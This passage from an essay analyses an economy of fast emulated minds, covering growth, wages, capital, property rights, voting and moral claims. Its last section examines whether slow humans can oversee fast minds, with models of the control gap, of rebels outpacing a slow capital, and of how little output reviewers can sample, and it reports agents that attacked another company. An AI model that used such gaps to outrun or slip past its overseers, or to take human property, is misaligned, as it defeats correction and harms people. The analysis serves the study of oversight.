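In an Econlib post a few days before that rejoinder, Caplan had gone further, writing that the economy would never double even in a year. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked him to name a bottleneck that no advance in technology could double within a year. Another reader, Elias Hakansson, pointed out that the politics and organisation of an em economy would also run a thousand times faster. This helps only if ems make the decisions. If a board of biological humans took six months to approve a power station, an economy that doubled every month would double six times before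 the board decided.

Magnus Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* cites long-range projections in which growth keeps slowing in most countries, and notes that economists who expect an explosion are outliers. These projections extrapolate from a period when people did nearly all the thinking, so they are weak evidence about an economy whose factories can make workers. They are still a reason to doubt that such an economy will arrive soon. A forecast that the economy will double every year looks defensible if ems or similar AIs become cheap, but a monthly doubling depends on several further conditions.

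### What happens to wages

The copying that speeds up growth would also drive down pay. Suppose an em lawyer earns $100 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Running another copy makes a profit of $99 an hour, so people will keep adding copies until the next one earns little more than its hardware costs. Hanson imagines "open source" ems who would let anyone copy them and would do any job for the price of the computing. Other workers could then charge extra only for being better than these ems. He estimates that scans of about 1,000 competing humans, along with many small improvements, would bring almost all wages to within a factor of four of hardware and utility costs.

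The first ems would not lower anyone's wages, since an hour of their work would cost at least $8,000 on current chips. But if the cost of an em at human speed fell from $40,000 an hour to 40 cents, a human doing the same work at the same pace could not charge much more than 40 cents an hour. At that rate, they would earn $3.20 for an eight-hour day, close to the World Bank's extreme poverty line.

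Machines have not usually had this effect. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson compares jobs to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. When the sea covers a job, people lose that work, but the jobs still above water often become more valuable. Mass-produced cars ruined saddle makers but raised the pay of machinists and designers. An em, however, is about equally good at most things people do, so the sea would cover most jobs at nearly the same time.

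Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result for artificial general intelligence, which he defines as making it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. As computing grows, output in his model becomes a simple sum. In a simplified form,

output = b × (C + c × H)

where C is the amount of computing, H is the number of hours humans work, c is the computing needed to reproduce an hour of human work, and b is the output from one unit of computing. An hour of human work is then worth b × c. Suppose humans start out producing 60% of output, and computing doubles every month for a year. Their hourly pay stays the same in this formula, but their share of output falls to 0.04%.

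Pay would fall if better software reduced c. It could also fall if b dropped because computing had become abundant, so stable pay is far from certain. In their published discussion of the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) say its predictions are about a world with abundant computing resources. The predictions do not cover how people would fare before computing becomes abundant.

Restrepo also doubts that machines would take every job. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential to growth, from supplementary work, which is not. Machines would eventually do all the bottleneck work, perhaps including chip design and power generation, but humans might keep some supplementary work, perhaps live theatre. Fortune (2026) quotes him as suggesting that much of today's work "may never be automated", because computing would have more important uses.

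### Comparative advantage and the jobs left for slow humans

According to the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The principle does not determine how much the weaker party will earn. If an em can write a report or cook a meal in an hour, while a human needs ten hours for the report and two for the meal, the human has a comparative advantage in cooking.

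If the number of ems is fixed and each report is worth $1,000, an em that stops writing reports for an hour to cook a meal gives up $1,000. It would pay a human almost that much to cook instead, which is nearly $500 an hour if the meal takes the human two hours. But if factories can supply another em for 40 cents an hour, that em can cook the meal for 40 cents, and the human earns only 20 cents an hour. The human's comparative advantage is the same in both cases, but the wage differs by a factor of nearly 2,500.

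The dispute about wages is therefore partly about whether computing stays scarce. A shortage of chips, land or electricity would protect human pay while it lasted. It would also slow growth, so human wages would probably have little of this protection in an economy that doubled every month.

Humans gain no advantage just from working at human speed, even in jobs that require it, such as nursing, where a nurse has to wait for a patient to finish a sentence, or teaching, where a teacher has to wait for a child to think. An em can also run at human speed (k = 1), at about the same cost per hour of experience. Humans keep an advantage where the customer wants a biological human or the law requires one. Hanson mentions that rich people might still want human servants and entertainers. If human owners became enormously wealthy and human hours stayed limited, pay for such work could rise well above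 today's level even as labour's share of output approached zero, but only people who had something those owners wanted could count on that pay.

### Living on capital

Hanson expects humans to live mainly on investments. They own nearly everything from which the em economy would grow, so as a group they could start out extremely rich. Caplan accepted this part of the scenario and therefore objected to Hanson's description of humans as marginalised. He wrote that nobody pities the majority shareholders of General Motors for not assembling cars themselves.

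The amount each person would need depends on how fast their investments grow. The table shows how much would last forever, assuming the person withdraws a month's spending at the start of each month, living costs stay the same, and the investments grow as fast as the economy.

| Doubling time | Savings needed |
|---|---|
| 15 years | 22 years of spending |
| 1 year | 18 months of spending |
| 1 month | 2 months of spending |

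Many people don't have even two months' savings, and the poorer half of the world's adults own only about 2% of its wealth. Someone with so little savings who lost their job would run out of money despite extraordinary growth, unless other people helped. The kind of asset also matters. Land in an em city might gain value as the economy grows, while a factory built for human workers could become worthless within weeks.

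Living costs might also rise, because human food needs land that an em economy could use for solar panels and computer halls. If the price of farmland rose in step with output while a person's savings doubled only half as many times, the savings would grow 4,096-fold in two years but buy only 1/4,096 as much land. Hanson places humans far from em cities, where land would presumably be cheaper, though perhaps not for long.

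Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, worry that not everyone could buy the right assets. An American with an ordinary retirement account cannot invest directly in the AI company xAI, they write, but the sultan of Oman can. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import machines and know-how that quickly make their workers more productive. If machines did all the work, those workers would no longer be a reason to invest there.

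Wars, revolutions and other shocks have broken up large fortunes. Trammell and Patel argue that if AI makes the world more stable, such shocks may stop, and a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from growing extreme. In Patel's summary of their essay, the heirs of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors end up controlling the galaxies.

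Their argument depends on machines becoming good enough substitutes for workers. When extra machines still need people to run them, more capital raises wages and lowers the return on capital. According to a summary of Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell's view is that capital and labour become "gross substitutes" under full automation, and owners can keep adding machines without having to share the gains with workers. Brian Albrecht disputes the essay in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) and separates several questions within it, such as how fast equipment wears out and who actually pays a tax on capital. Wear matters a great deal in a fast economy. Hanson expects ems to build less durable equipment because something better would soon replace it, so an owner would have to keep reinvesting just to maintain their capital.

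In *Dos Capital*, his reply to Trammell and Patel, Mowshowitz complains that these debates often leave their key assumptions unstated. One that matters here is that today's owners would keep up with the market and retain their property rights.

### How a human share shrinks

A person can become much richer and still own a shrinking part of the economy. If the economy doubles every month, money left idle for a month loses half its share. Money that earns slightly less than the growth rate loses its share more slowly:

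share after n doublings = starting share × 2^(−f × n)

where f is the fraction by which returns fall short of growth. If returns are 5% below the growth rate, then f = 0.05, and the owner's wealth goes through 22.8 doublings in two years instead of 24. Its share falls to about 44% of what it was.

| Return compared with the growth rate | Growth of wealth in two years | Part of the original share left |
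|---|---|---|
| Equal | 17 million-fold | 100% |
| 5% lower | 7.3 million-fold | 44% |
| 10% lower | 3.2 million-fold | 19% |
| 50% lower | 4,096-fold | 0.02% |

At today's pace, losing 56% of one's share to the same 5% shortfall would take 360 years.

Human owners would find it hard to avoid such shortfalls. A kilo-em trader has eleven months to study the market while a human owner sleeps for eight hours, and 38 years while the owner takes a two-week holiday. By the time a human read about a new industry, fast investors would have bought the best parts of it.

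A human could hire a fast digital mind to manage their assets, but it would experience 83 years between monthly reports. If it charged 1% per subjective year, its fee would exceed the economy's 0.8% growth over the same period, and the client would get poorer. For the client's wealth to grow at 95% of the economy's rate, the fee could be only about 0.04% per subjective year. Today's cheapest index funds, which make almost no investment decisions, charge about that much per year.

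An index fund might also be the best choice in an em economy, because it could hold a small piece of every company and leave fast decisions to people who trade against one another. But Hanson expects em finance to give more support to private companies, whose shares such a fund could not easily buy. Owners would also need a way to check that a manager was not stealing from them, and a two-day audit by humans would give a dishonest kilo-em more than five subjective years to hide the evidence.

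Hanson expects humans to control a slowly falling fraction of income. He reports in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that Caplan disagreed, because Caplan thinks ems would be slaves and own nothing, leaving humans with all the wealth. If ems can own property, the human share is likely to fall, because ems can also save and will often invest more skilfully. A review in *Reason* magazine, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, predicts that humans will do well at first, but that resources will then flow increasingly to companies and institutions that ems control.

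### Whether property rights would hold

These calculations assume that ems would respect human property. Hanson's main argument for this is an analogy with retirees. Workers today could take retirees' savings but rarely do, partly because it would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on. Workers also have retired parents and friends. Ems would have similar reasons for restraint if they used the same courts, banks and contracts as humans and still had ties to humans. Ems who owned property or managed other people's money would have a direct interest in opposing seizures.

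Hanson acknowledges a gap in the analogy, since workers expect to retire one day but ems do not expect to become human. He replies that ems also retire, and that retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways. A law that took property from everyone who no longer worked would threaten ems as well as humans, but a law aimed only at biological humans would not threaten ems.

Caplan objected that ems would live through millennia in a single calendar year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he calculated, the chance per calendar year would be about 40%. That requires about 100 generations a year, which fits 30-year generations of ems running 3,000 times as fast as humans (k = 3,000). Kilo-ems would have only 33 such generations a year, so the risk would be 15% a year, or 28% over a two-year era. Caplan chose the 0.5% as an illustration, and the result could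 easily be much lower. At 0.05% per generation, the risk for kilo-ems would be less than 2% a year.

Hanson answered that he had offered only a "reasonable hope", not a guarantee. Caplan asked again whether the calculation was wrong, and if so, why. It may be wrong because generations of ems would not replace each other as human generations do. An em could live through many generations and remember the original agreement with humans, or even remember being human. Caplan does not expect ems to seize human property, because he thinks people would choose docile workers to copy. But he believes human-like ems would probably treat humans terribly.

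Property has sometimes lasted for centuries and sometimes been lost or seized. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, and both cities still had money from the bequests 200 years later. But in England, Henry VIII took the monasteries' lands in the 1530s, although donors had given many of them in perpetuity. Many waqfs, Islamic charitable endowments meant to be permanent, have also disappeared. Russia's insurers lost their businesses after the 1917 revolution.

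These cases are alarming if a year of kilo-em history is as dangerous to property as a thousand years of human history, which is not certain. Some seizures follow from long political change, which ems could fit into a few months, while others follow from economic upheaval. The economy has doubled ten times in the industrial era, and property survived in Britain and the United States but not in Russia or China. Twenty-four more doublings would severely test property, even if they felt slow to the ems.

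The temptation to seize human property would also change over time. At the beginning, ems would be few, fairly slow and dependent on power stations that humans run, so they could hardly take much by force. A year or two later, humans might own so little of the economy that seizing their share would make no visible difference to the average em. The Reason review suggests that ems might not even bother to buy it all up. In between, ems would already outnumber humans, who would still own a large part of the economy but do almost none of the work. That is when human property would depend most on whatever political power humans still had.

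## Political influence and moral claims at different speeds

Humans hold political power mainly through institutions that run on calendar time. Voters choose a government every few years, legislatures debate a bill for months, and courts give the losing side a few weeks to appeal. These periods suit people who all live at about the same pace. In a society where humans and ems live at different speeds, no single length would suit everyone.

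### Institutions that run on the calendar

If voters elected a kilo-em president, its four-year term would last 4,000 subjective years. It would probably not stay fit for the job that long. Hanson expects ems to lose their mental flexibility within a few subjective centuries, which a kilo-em would live through within months of taking office.

Elections every four subjective years would be just as awkward, because four years for a kilo-em are 35 hours for a human. Human voters would have to choose a government almost five times a week. A voting age of 18 would cause a similar problem. An em that grew up at k = 1,000 would reach it in less than a week if the law counted subjective years, but would wait 18,000 subjective years if the law counted calendar years.

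Careful lawmaking is slow even by human standards. The European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act, the first broad law on artificial intelligence in a major jurisdiction.

| Stage of the AI Act | Calendar time | Time for a kilo-em |
|---|---|---|
| From the Commission's proposal (21 April 2021) to the member states' position (6 December 2022) | 594 days | 1,626 years |
| To the European Parliament's position (14 June 2023) | 190 days | 520 years |
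| To a political agreement (9 December 2023) | 178 days | 487 years |
| To entry into force (1 August 2024) | 236 days | 646 years |
| *Whole process* | *1,198 days* | *3,280 years* |

The last stage includes a routine 20-day wait after publication, which would be 55 years for a kilo-em. The Act then allowed two more years before most of its rules applied.

Legislators struggled to keep up with AI development even at k = 1. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose AI models to the draft.

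Still, 3,280 years exaggerates how outdated such a law would be. If a tenth of the work of developing technology kept its old pace, Amdahl's law implies that the Act would arrive after about 33 years' worth of technical change, which is still enough to make a law about computers badly outdated. Opinions and alliances among kilo-ems might change far more than that, because those changes don't depend on laboratory work.

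### Late to the debate and slow to bargain

A council of kilo-ems could debate a proposal for a subjective month in 43 minutes. A human who read about the decision in the news twelve hours later would join the discussion 16 subjective months after it ended. By then the ems might have signed contracts and built careers on the result, and reopening the question would be far harder for them than listening to the human at the start would have been.

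In Fitch's interview with him, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson describes the same problem in music. An em could speed up, visit a fast culture and discover a new style, but by the time it had slowed down and its friends had tried the music, the fast culture would have moved on. He compares very slow retired ems to ghosts, who are all around but know little of what is going on, have little influence and seem obsessed with the past. He was talking about ems, but a human among kilo-ems would be in much the same position.

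Slow people would also do badly in negotiations that can go ahead without them. Suppose a parliament has one human party and two parties of kilo-ems, and any two of the three can form a government. If the ems need a subjective hour for each offer, their two parties can exchange a hundred offers in six minutes, while the human negotiator would still be reading the first. Humans would get into government mainly when the two em parties could not agree.

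It would be different if nobody could act without the humans' consent. In a well-known model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein (1982), two parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, and each loses something by waiting. When offers follow each other quickly,

human's share = r(em) / (r(em) + r(human))

where each r is the rate at which waiting costs that party, per calendar year. If delay costs both sides 3% per subjective year, it costs the kilo-em a thousand times as much per calendar year, and the human gets 99.9% of the money. Being slow is an advantage here because the other side is desperate to finish.

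The em could avoid experiencing the delay by pausing itself until the human replied, although rivals who kept running would get ahead. It could also find someone else to deal with. Humans would therefore have this advantage only while they controlled something that ems needed and could not get elsewhere.

### When states need their citizens less

For most of history, governments have depended on their people's work and cooperation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this dependence has protected citizens at least as much as elections have. Workers pay taxes, soldiers and police decide whether to obey orders, and officials and judges use their own judgment when they apply the law. Even a dictator needs enough of these people to cooperate. If AI companies supplied the revenue and machines did the policing, a government could ignore its citizens, who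 might go on voting with little effect.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxpayers. *Position* (2026), which argues for a "token tax" on AI, makes the same comparison and adds that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens are fairly well off but have little say in government. Norway is also rich in oil and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil, and its government still relies on its citizens' work and taxes. The oil states are better evidence that citizens could lose their political voice than that they would end up poor.

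Most of this argument does not depend on speed. If digital minds ran at k = 1 but cost less than people, a government could still replace its taxpayers, police and clerks with them. But Kulveit and colleagues do rely on speed in some places. They expect regulators to fall behind AI development and think that companies which keep humans in charge of decisions will lose to faster competitors. They also worry that AI systems might produce and refine new ideologies faster than people could learn to resist them, whereas societies have usually had time to learn from experience which ideologies are dangerous. One remedy they propose is to make democratic processes faster.

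Speed also affects how long citizens would have to respond. In the earlier example based on Restrepo's model, human labour's share of output fell from 60% to 0.04% in a year. A government that taxed wages and profits at the same rate would stop depending on workers for revenue between elections. *Position* urges legislatures to pass the tax it proposes in advance, while governments still have a reason to care about the people the tax would help.

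The sociological objection is that people would resist this. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would slow it down. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. The people losing work this time are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts a global and permanent outcome.

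Jedlička is right that resistance is likely, but it would have to succeed in the time available. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death about a year after the Luddites' first attacks. Kilo-em police would have a thousand subjective years to study a movement that took humans a year to organise. Differences between countries might not last either. If one region's economy doubled every month while another kept ems out and stood still, the first would grow 4,096-fold relative to the second in a year. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about competition, which is why they regard limits on AI as stopgaps unless most countries adopt them.

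*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI agents called the A-corp, contains the simpler reply that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That may well be true in law. But Kulveit and colleagues already assume that elections would continue, and worry that politicians would depend on AI systems to write the laws and explain them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. More automation does not establish either condition. Speed mostly affects whether people can regain influence. A country that automated its civil service over 30 years could notice the damage and rehire people. If the change took 18 months, there might be nobody left who remembered how to do the jobs, and the new systems would have had plenty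 of time to become indispensable.

### Leaders who run faster than their people

Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more practical among ems than among humans, partly because a ruler could run faster than everyone else. Human rulers have to delegate because they have little time. A mayor running at 1,000 times human speed could spend ten subjective minutes on each of 100,000 letters from residents and finish in under 17 hours of clock time. It would need fewer deputies, so fewer people could stop it from doing something foolish.

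Rulers could also give sensitive posts to spurs, their own short-lived copies. To reassure suspicious citizens, they could use what Hanson calls a safe. The ruler and a citizen each send a copy into a sealed computer, where the ruler's copy explains its secret reasons. Only a yes or no comes out, which tells the citizen whether its copy was convinced. Humans have no copy to send, so they would have to trust the ruler or an em who went in on their behalf.

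Hanson does not claim great confidence in predictions this detailed. *Book Review* (2016), from the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes him as expecting his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and for at least 10% overall. The basic point about delegation seems sounder than most, since it requires only that speed gives a leader more time. A leader who held weekly press conferences, for example, would have 19 subjective years to prepare for each one. It is harder to say whether citizens would accept such a leader.

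### Three ways to count votes

Hanson also writes that giving every em one vote would work badly. As Fitch summarises the objection, the rule would encourage people to make large numbers of cheap, low-functioning ems, which might exist only on election day. If an em cost 40 cents an hour, someone could run a copy for a minute, just long enough to vote, for less than a cent. With enough spare hardware, a billion votes would cost under $7 million.

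A participant in the LessWrong discussion *ideas wanted democracy in an em world* said democracy succeeded more by luck than by design, because it happened to suit the conditions in which it was tried. One of those conditions is that nobody can manufacture adult voters.

Hanson considers votes weighted by speed feasible. For example, a town of 1,000 humans and 10 kilo-ems might vote on whether to turn a park into a computer hall, with all the humans wanting to keep the park and all the ems wanting the hall. The last column shows the result if one kilo-em instead uses its processing power to run 1,000 copies of itself at k = 1.

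| Voting rule | Votes for the park | Votes for the hall | After one kilo-em splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 1,000 | 10 | The hall wins by 1,009 to 1,000 |
| Votes weighted by speed | 1,000 | 10,000 | No change |
| Separate majorities of humans and ems | 1,000 of 1,000 humans | 10 of 10 ems | Still no decision, but the copies control the em vote |

If each mind gets one vote, the humans win easily, but a single em can change that by splitting into many slower copies that each get a vote. Weighting votes by speed removes this reason to split, but it lets any two kilo-ems, which run at a thousand times human speed, outvote all the humans.

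A compromise between these rules does not help much. Suppose a mind that runs at speed k gets w(k) votes. An em that splits into n equal copies with the same total processing power gets n × w(k/n) votes instead. The two totals are equal for every n only if votes are proportional to speed. If the town tried to protect humans by giving a kilo-em just four votes, the em could still get a thousand by splitting. Any rule that gives fast minds less than their full proportion of votes therefore has to limit copying or treat humans as a separate group. (Where memory is expensive, as on present chips, the cost of storing 1,000 brains would discourage splitting.)

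Speed-weighted votes would need intrusive monitoring, as Hanson acknowledges. An em could move to faster hardware the day before an election and move back the day after, so officials would have to measure its speed over the whole term. They would need to track which computers it used and when it worked, rested or paused, and check that a computer supposedly running a citizen at k = 1,000 was not running something else. Humans would not need this monitoring because their speed is already known.

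The rule would also come close to selling votes, because speed costs money. Companies already do this when they give shareholders one vote per share. The online book Plurality warns that someone who buys 51% of a company can strip its assets at the expense of the other 49%. In the town, ems would have 91% of the votes. If they could vote on property as well as parks, humans could legally lose everything they owned.

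Separate majorities would prevent this. The European Union's member states use a related rule, under which most laws need the support of 55% of the countries, representing 65% of the population. But if the two groups disagreed, the existing rules would stay in force. This would suit humans as long as those rules protected them and ems could not do what they wanted without a vote. Separate majorities would also give 1,000 humans a veto over any number of ems.

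Denying ems the vote altogether would be simpler, but it might be a serious injustice. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary AI called Emma, whose mind is much like an adult human's. Laws and economic rules shape her life, yet she cannot vote, own property or sign a contract, and her makers do not let her develop political views because these might annoy customers. Her interest in having a say seems the same as anyone else's. An em would have an even clearer complaint, since it might remember voting as a human.

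### Whether fast minds have larger moral claims

Speed-weighted voting would look fairer if an hour of calendar time held a thousand times as much welfare for a kilo-em as for a human. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky support something like this premise in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Under their principle of the subjective rate of time, when the length of an experience matters morally, the relevant length is the subjective one. If a human and a fast AI are both in pain, the AI suffers for longer during each second of delay, which is a reason to help it first.

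A headache shows why the principle is attractive. Suppose an em has a headache that lasts an hour by its own clock. At k = 1,000, the headache lasts 3.6 seconds of calendar time, while at a thousandth of human speed it lasts about six weeks. The em goes through the same brain states at both speeds, complains in the same words, and would pay the same amount for a painkiller. If the badness of the headache depended on calendar time, a technician could make it vastly worse by slowing down the computer, without the em ever noticing.

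The philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubts this reasoning. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2023), he argues that no known account of subjective duration makes it plausible that it determines how good or bad an experience is overall. If subjective duration is how long an experience seems to last, then a toothache gets worse when the patient loses track of time and overestimates how long the pain has lasted. If it is the number of separate moments a mind perceives per second, then an injured bird might suffer more than an injured human simply because it has faster vision.

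These doubts weaken comparisons between species more than comparisons between an em and a faster copy of itself. Speeding up an em multiplies its perceptions, thoughts and judgments of time by the same factor, so we don't need to decide which of them matters. Mogensen also suggests that subjective duration may not matter in itself, which would affect ems too. But anyone who thinks calendar time matters instead has to explain how slowing down the computer harms the em with the headache.

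The factor of 1,000 could still be too high, because a good life may involve more than experience. A kilo-em whose greatest wish is to see a human friend's daughter grow up will see it happen once, after 18,000 subjective years, so it does not get a thousand times as much of what it wants. The principle also applies only if ems are conscious, which Karnofsky considers likely but not certain.

Carl Shulman and Bostrom discuss much larger claims in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), where they use the term "super-beneficiary" for a mind that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. A mind might qualify by running faster, needing very few resources to run, having more intense pleasures or being easy to copy in large numbers. Someone who wanted only to maximise total well-being would give all resources to such minds and none to humans.

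Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the conflict may be milder than it sounds. If digital minds received 99.99% of all resources and humans received 0.01%, total well-being would be almost as high as possible. Humans could also do very well, because an economy with digital minds might be so large that 0.01% of it would make them all rich. The division works only if humans actually receive their share and keep it, which depends on politics.

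Being fast does not by itself give an em a much stronger claim on resources. Up to the top cheap speed, an hour of experience costs roughly the same for fast and slow ems, so a government with a fixed budget for em welfare would have little reason to prefer one fast em to a thousand slow ones. Speed matters more in emergencies, but an em, unlike a human, can be paused until help arrives.

A kilo-em should not necessarily have a thousand votes, even if it has a thousand times as much welfare at stake. Democracies don't give a 20-year-old more votes than a 90-year-old, although the younger voter will probably live with the result for much longer. Equal votes also protect people from being ignored, and slow minds would need this protection most.

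### How slow institutions bind faster actors

Slow institutions already control faster ones. Shareholders who meet once a year can replace executives who make decisions every day. Constitutions that change a few times in a century limit governments that issue orders every week. Sandberg describes societies as having layers that move at different speeds, with constitutions beneath laws, and laws beneath policies, social norms and fashions. The slow layers are useful because they change slowly enough for people to plan around them.

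A group can also keep political influence long after losing its economic importance. In the interview with Fitch, Hanson compares humans in an em world to farmers, whom industry pushed to the margins. Farming now produces less than 2% of the European Union's output, yet farm payments take up about a third of the EU's budget. Farmers have kept votes, organisations and public sympathy. But they also live at the same speed as everyone else, so the comparison is only partly encouraging for humans.

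Human courts would struggle to punish fast ems unless they changed their penalties. Suppose a company run by kilo-ems breaks the law and a human court takes two years to impose a fine of $1 billion. If investments double every month, the company can cover the fine by setting aside $60 on the day of the offence. The court could fix this by adding interest at the market rate. By then the em responsible would be 2,000 subjective years older and probably retired, so the court would also need someone else to punish. Hanson expects groups of copies of the same person, which he calls clans, to share legal liability. A clan that wanted to protect its reputation would still have a reason to obey a slow court.

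All of these institutions need someone to enforce their decisions. A judge can command a billionaire because police officers, bank clerks and prison guards will carry out the order, and they act as quickly as the billionaire does. Most of the people enforcing human laws on kilo-ems would have to be fast minds themselves.

The main alternative is to control the resources that fast minds need. *Rapid fire governance*, a blog post, proposes that the US Congress should be able to stop paying for the computers that run the executive branch's AI agents, because a month's delay might amount to years at AI speed. Congress would need to make only one decision, but it would still have to act quickly. If it took a day to vote, agents running at k = 1,000 would have 2.7 subjective years to prepare for the shutdown.

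Sandberg uses the example of an empire to explain how slow authorities can lose control. If a rebellious province can raise an army before the capital's troops arrive, the empire cannot hold together. Allowing for the province's speed, the capital keeps control only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to travel < planning time / k + building time

Suppose the province needs 60 days to plan its rebellion and 60 days to build defences. The capital needs 10 days to hear about it, 20 days to decide what to do and 40 days to send an army. At human speed, the army arrives after 70 days and finds the province only partly prepared. If the rebels think a thousand times faster, their planning takes an hour and a half, and the defences are ready ten days before the army arrives. But if the defences took 75 days to build, the army would get there first however fast the rebels thought.

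Digital rebels who only had to secure a computer network might need almost no time for construction. A human government would then be too late even if it responded within an hour.

Sandberg concludes that organisations that cannot decentralise risk rebellion, and that their faster parts may have an incentive to break away because the centre holds them back. A traditional solution is to appoint a local governor with the power to act immediately. Among kilo-ems, the governor would also have to be fast. After a calendar year, it would have lived with the people it governed for a thousand subjective years and might no longer be loyal to the capital.

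There is some historical evidence for both sides. News of the first battles of the American Revolution took more than five weeks to reach London in 1775. The colonies formed an army within two months of the fighting, while Britain's main expedition didn't arrive until the following summer. But Spain ruled the Philippines for more than 300 years, even though an exchange of letters between Manila and Madrid could take two years for much of that time. A human government that always replied within a day would keep kilo-ems waiting about as long in subjective time.

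The Philippines remained under Spanish rule despite its distance from Spain, partly because Manila's Spanish colony lived on silver shipped from Mexico. Ems would similarly depend on electricity, new chips and repairs. While humans controlled these supplies, even very fast ems would have a strong reason to wait for humans to answer. If ems took over the power stations and chip factories, humans would need reliable allies among them by then.

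## Whether slow humans can oversee fast minds

Humans who controlled the power stations could shut fast minds down, but they would have to know when. Meaningful oversight has four steps: noticing that something is happening, understanding it well enough to judge it, deciding what to do, and acting while that can still change the outcome.

As with the empire and its rebellious province in Sandberg's example, the four steps together must take less time than the problem takes to develop. Machines shorten some of these steps much more than others. Satellites and radar can detect a missile launch very quickly. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which is just about enough for a telephone call between the two governments. It takes only about five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi, which leaves hardly any time to find out whether the launch was an accident, however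 good the radar is.

Overseers can take days to understand what a system has done, even if they built it. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, and OpenAI identified them as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

### The control gap

The control gap is the difference between the speed of a process and the speed at which its controller can notice, decide and act. Sandberg, who calls it a cybernetic gap, gives the example of steering a boat. A helmsman who reacts too slowly turns too far one way and then too far back, so the boat sways from side to side.

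A thermostat has the same problem. Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute while the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute while it is off, and the thermostat switches the heater at 20 degrees. If the sensor lags half a minute behind the room, the temperature swings between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees. If it lags ten minutes, the heater stays on until the room reaches 30 degrees, then stays off until it falls to 10. The owner would do better to remove the thermostat and leave the heater at half power. Sandberg makes the same point about controllers in general, which can become worse than useless once they can no longer track what they control.

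Only the thermostat's speed relative to the room's matters. If the room warmed and cooled a thousand times faster, a half-minute lag would be as bad as a lag of more than eight hours is now. If the thermostat sped up by the same factor, the temperature swing would shrink back to half a degree.

The room's temperature drifts at a steady rate, but many problems grow faster as they get bigger, because each mistake leads to others. A disturbance that grows at rate r reaches the following size after a delay T:

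size after the delay = size at the start × e^(rT)

Here T is the total time the overseer needs for all four steps. Suppose a group of human researchers adopts a mistaken assumption, and the number of results that depend on it doubles every 30 days, so r is about 0.023 per day. In a group that works a thousand times faster, the number doubles every 43 minutes, and r is about 23 per day.

| Delay before the overseer acts | Growth of the problem in the human group | Growth at k = 1,000 |
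|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Almost none | 1.6% |
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 2.6-fold |
| 8 hours | 0.8% | 2,200-fold |
| 1 day | 2.3% | 11 billion-fold |
| 10 days | 26% | More than 10¹⁰⁰-fold |

An overseer who takes ten days to correct the human group lets the problem grow by about a quarter. To keep the growth that small in the fast group, the overseer would have to finish in 14 minutes.

No research group could produce 11 billion times as many wrong results in a day, because it would run out of work first. In practice, the mistake would spread as far as it could before anyone stepped in. The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, spread similarly in January 2003. The number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, and within ten minutes the worm had reached roughly 90% of the machines it could infect, before most of the people responsible for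 them could respond.

Earlier detection gives the overseer of the fast group little extra time. Noticing the mistake when it is a tenth of the size adds less than two and a half hours, compared with 100 days for the overseer of the human group.

However, r does not always rise with k. An error can spread a thousand times faster among kilo-ems than among humans, but an error in a drug still spreads only as fast as pharmacists hand out the pills. The drug's overseers therefore have about as long as they do today.

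### More output than anyone can read

Even an overseer who reacts instantly has to know which work to check. Suppose a kilo-em writes 2,000 words of notes, code and reports each working day, and both the em and its human reader work eight hours a day, five days a week, by their own clocks. The em writes 10 million words per calendar week. At 240 words a minute without a break, the reader can read 576,000 of them, just under 6%.

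The share falls further if the overseers want to see how the em reached its conclusions. An em that wrote down its reasoning at the speed of speech would produce 360 million words a week. One person could read 0.16% of that, so it would take 625 full-time readers to cover it all.

A thousand ems at human speed would write as much as one kilo-em, so this limit comes from the total amount of thinking. A kilo-em's overseers also face the control gap, which comes from speed.

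Random sampling helps a great deal with common faults and very little with rare ones. If the reader covers a share s of the documents and m of them contain a fault, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − s)^m

The table assumes documents of 1,000 words each.

| Faulty documents that week | Chance of finding one among 10,000 documents | Chance of finding one among 360,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
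| 100 | 99.7% | 15% |
| 10 | 45% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 5.8% | 0.16% |

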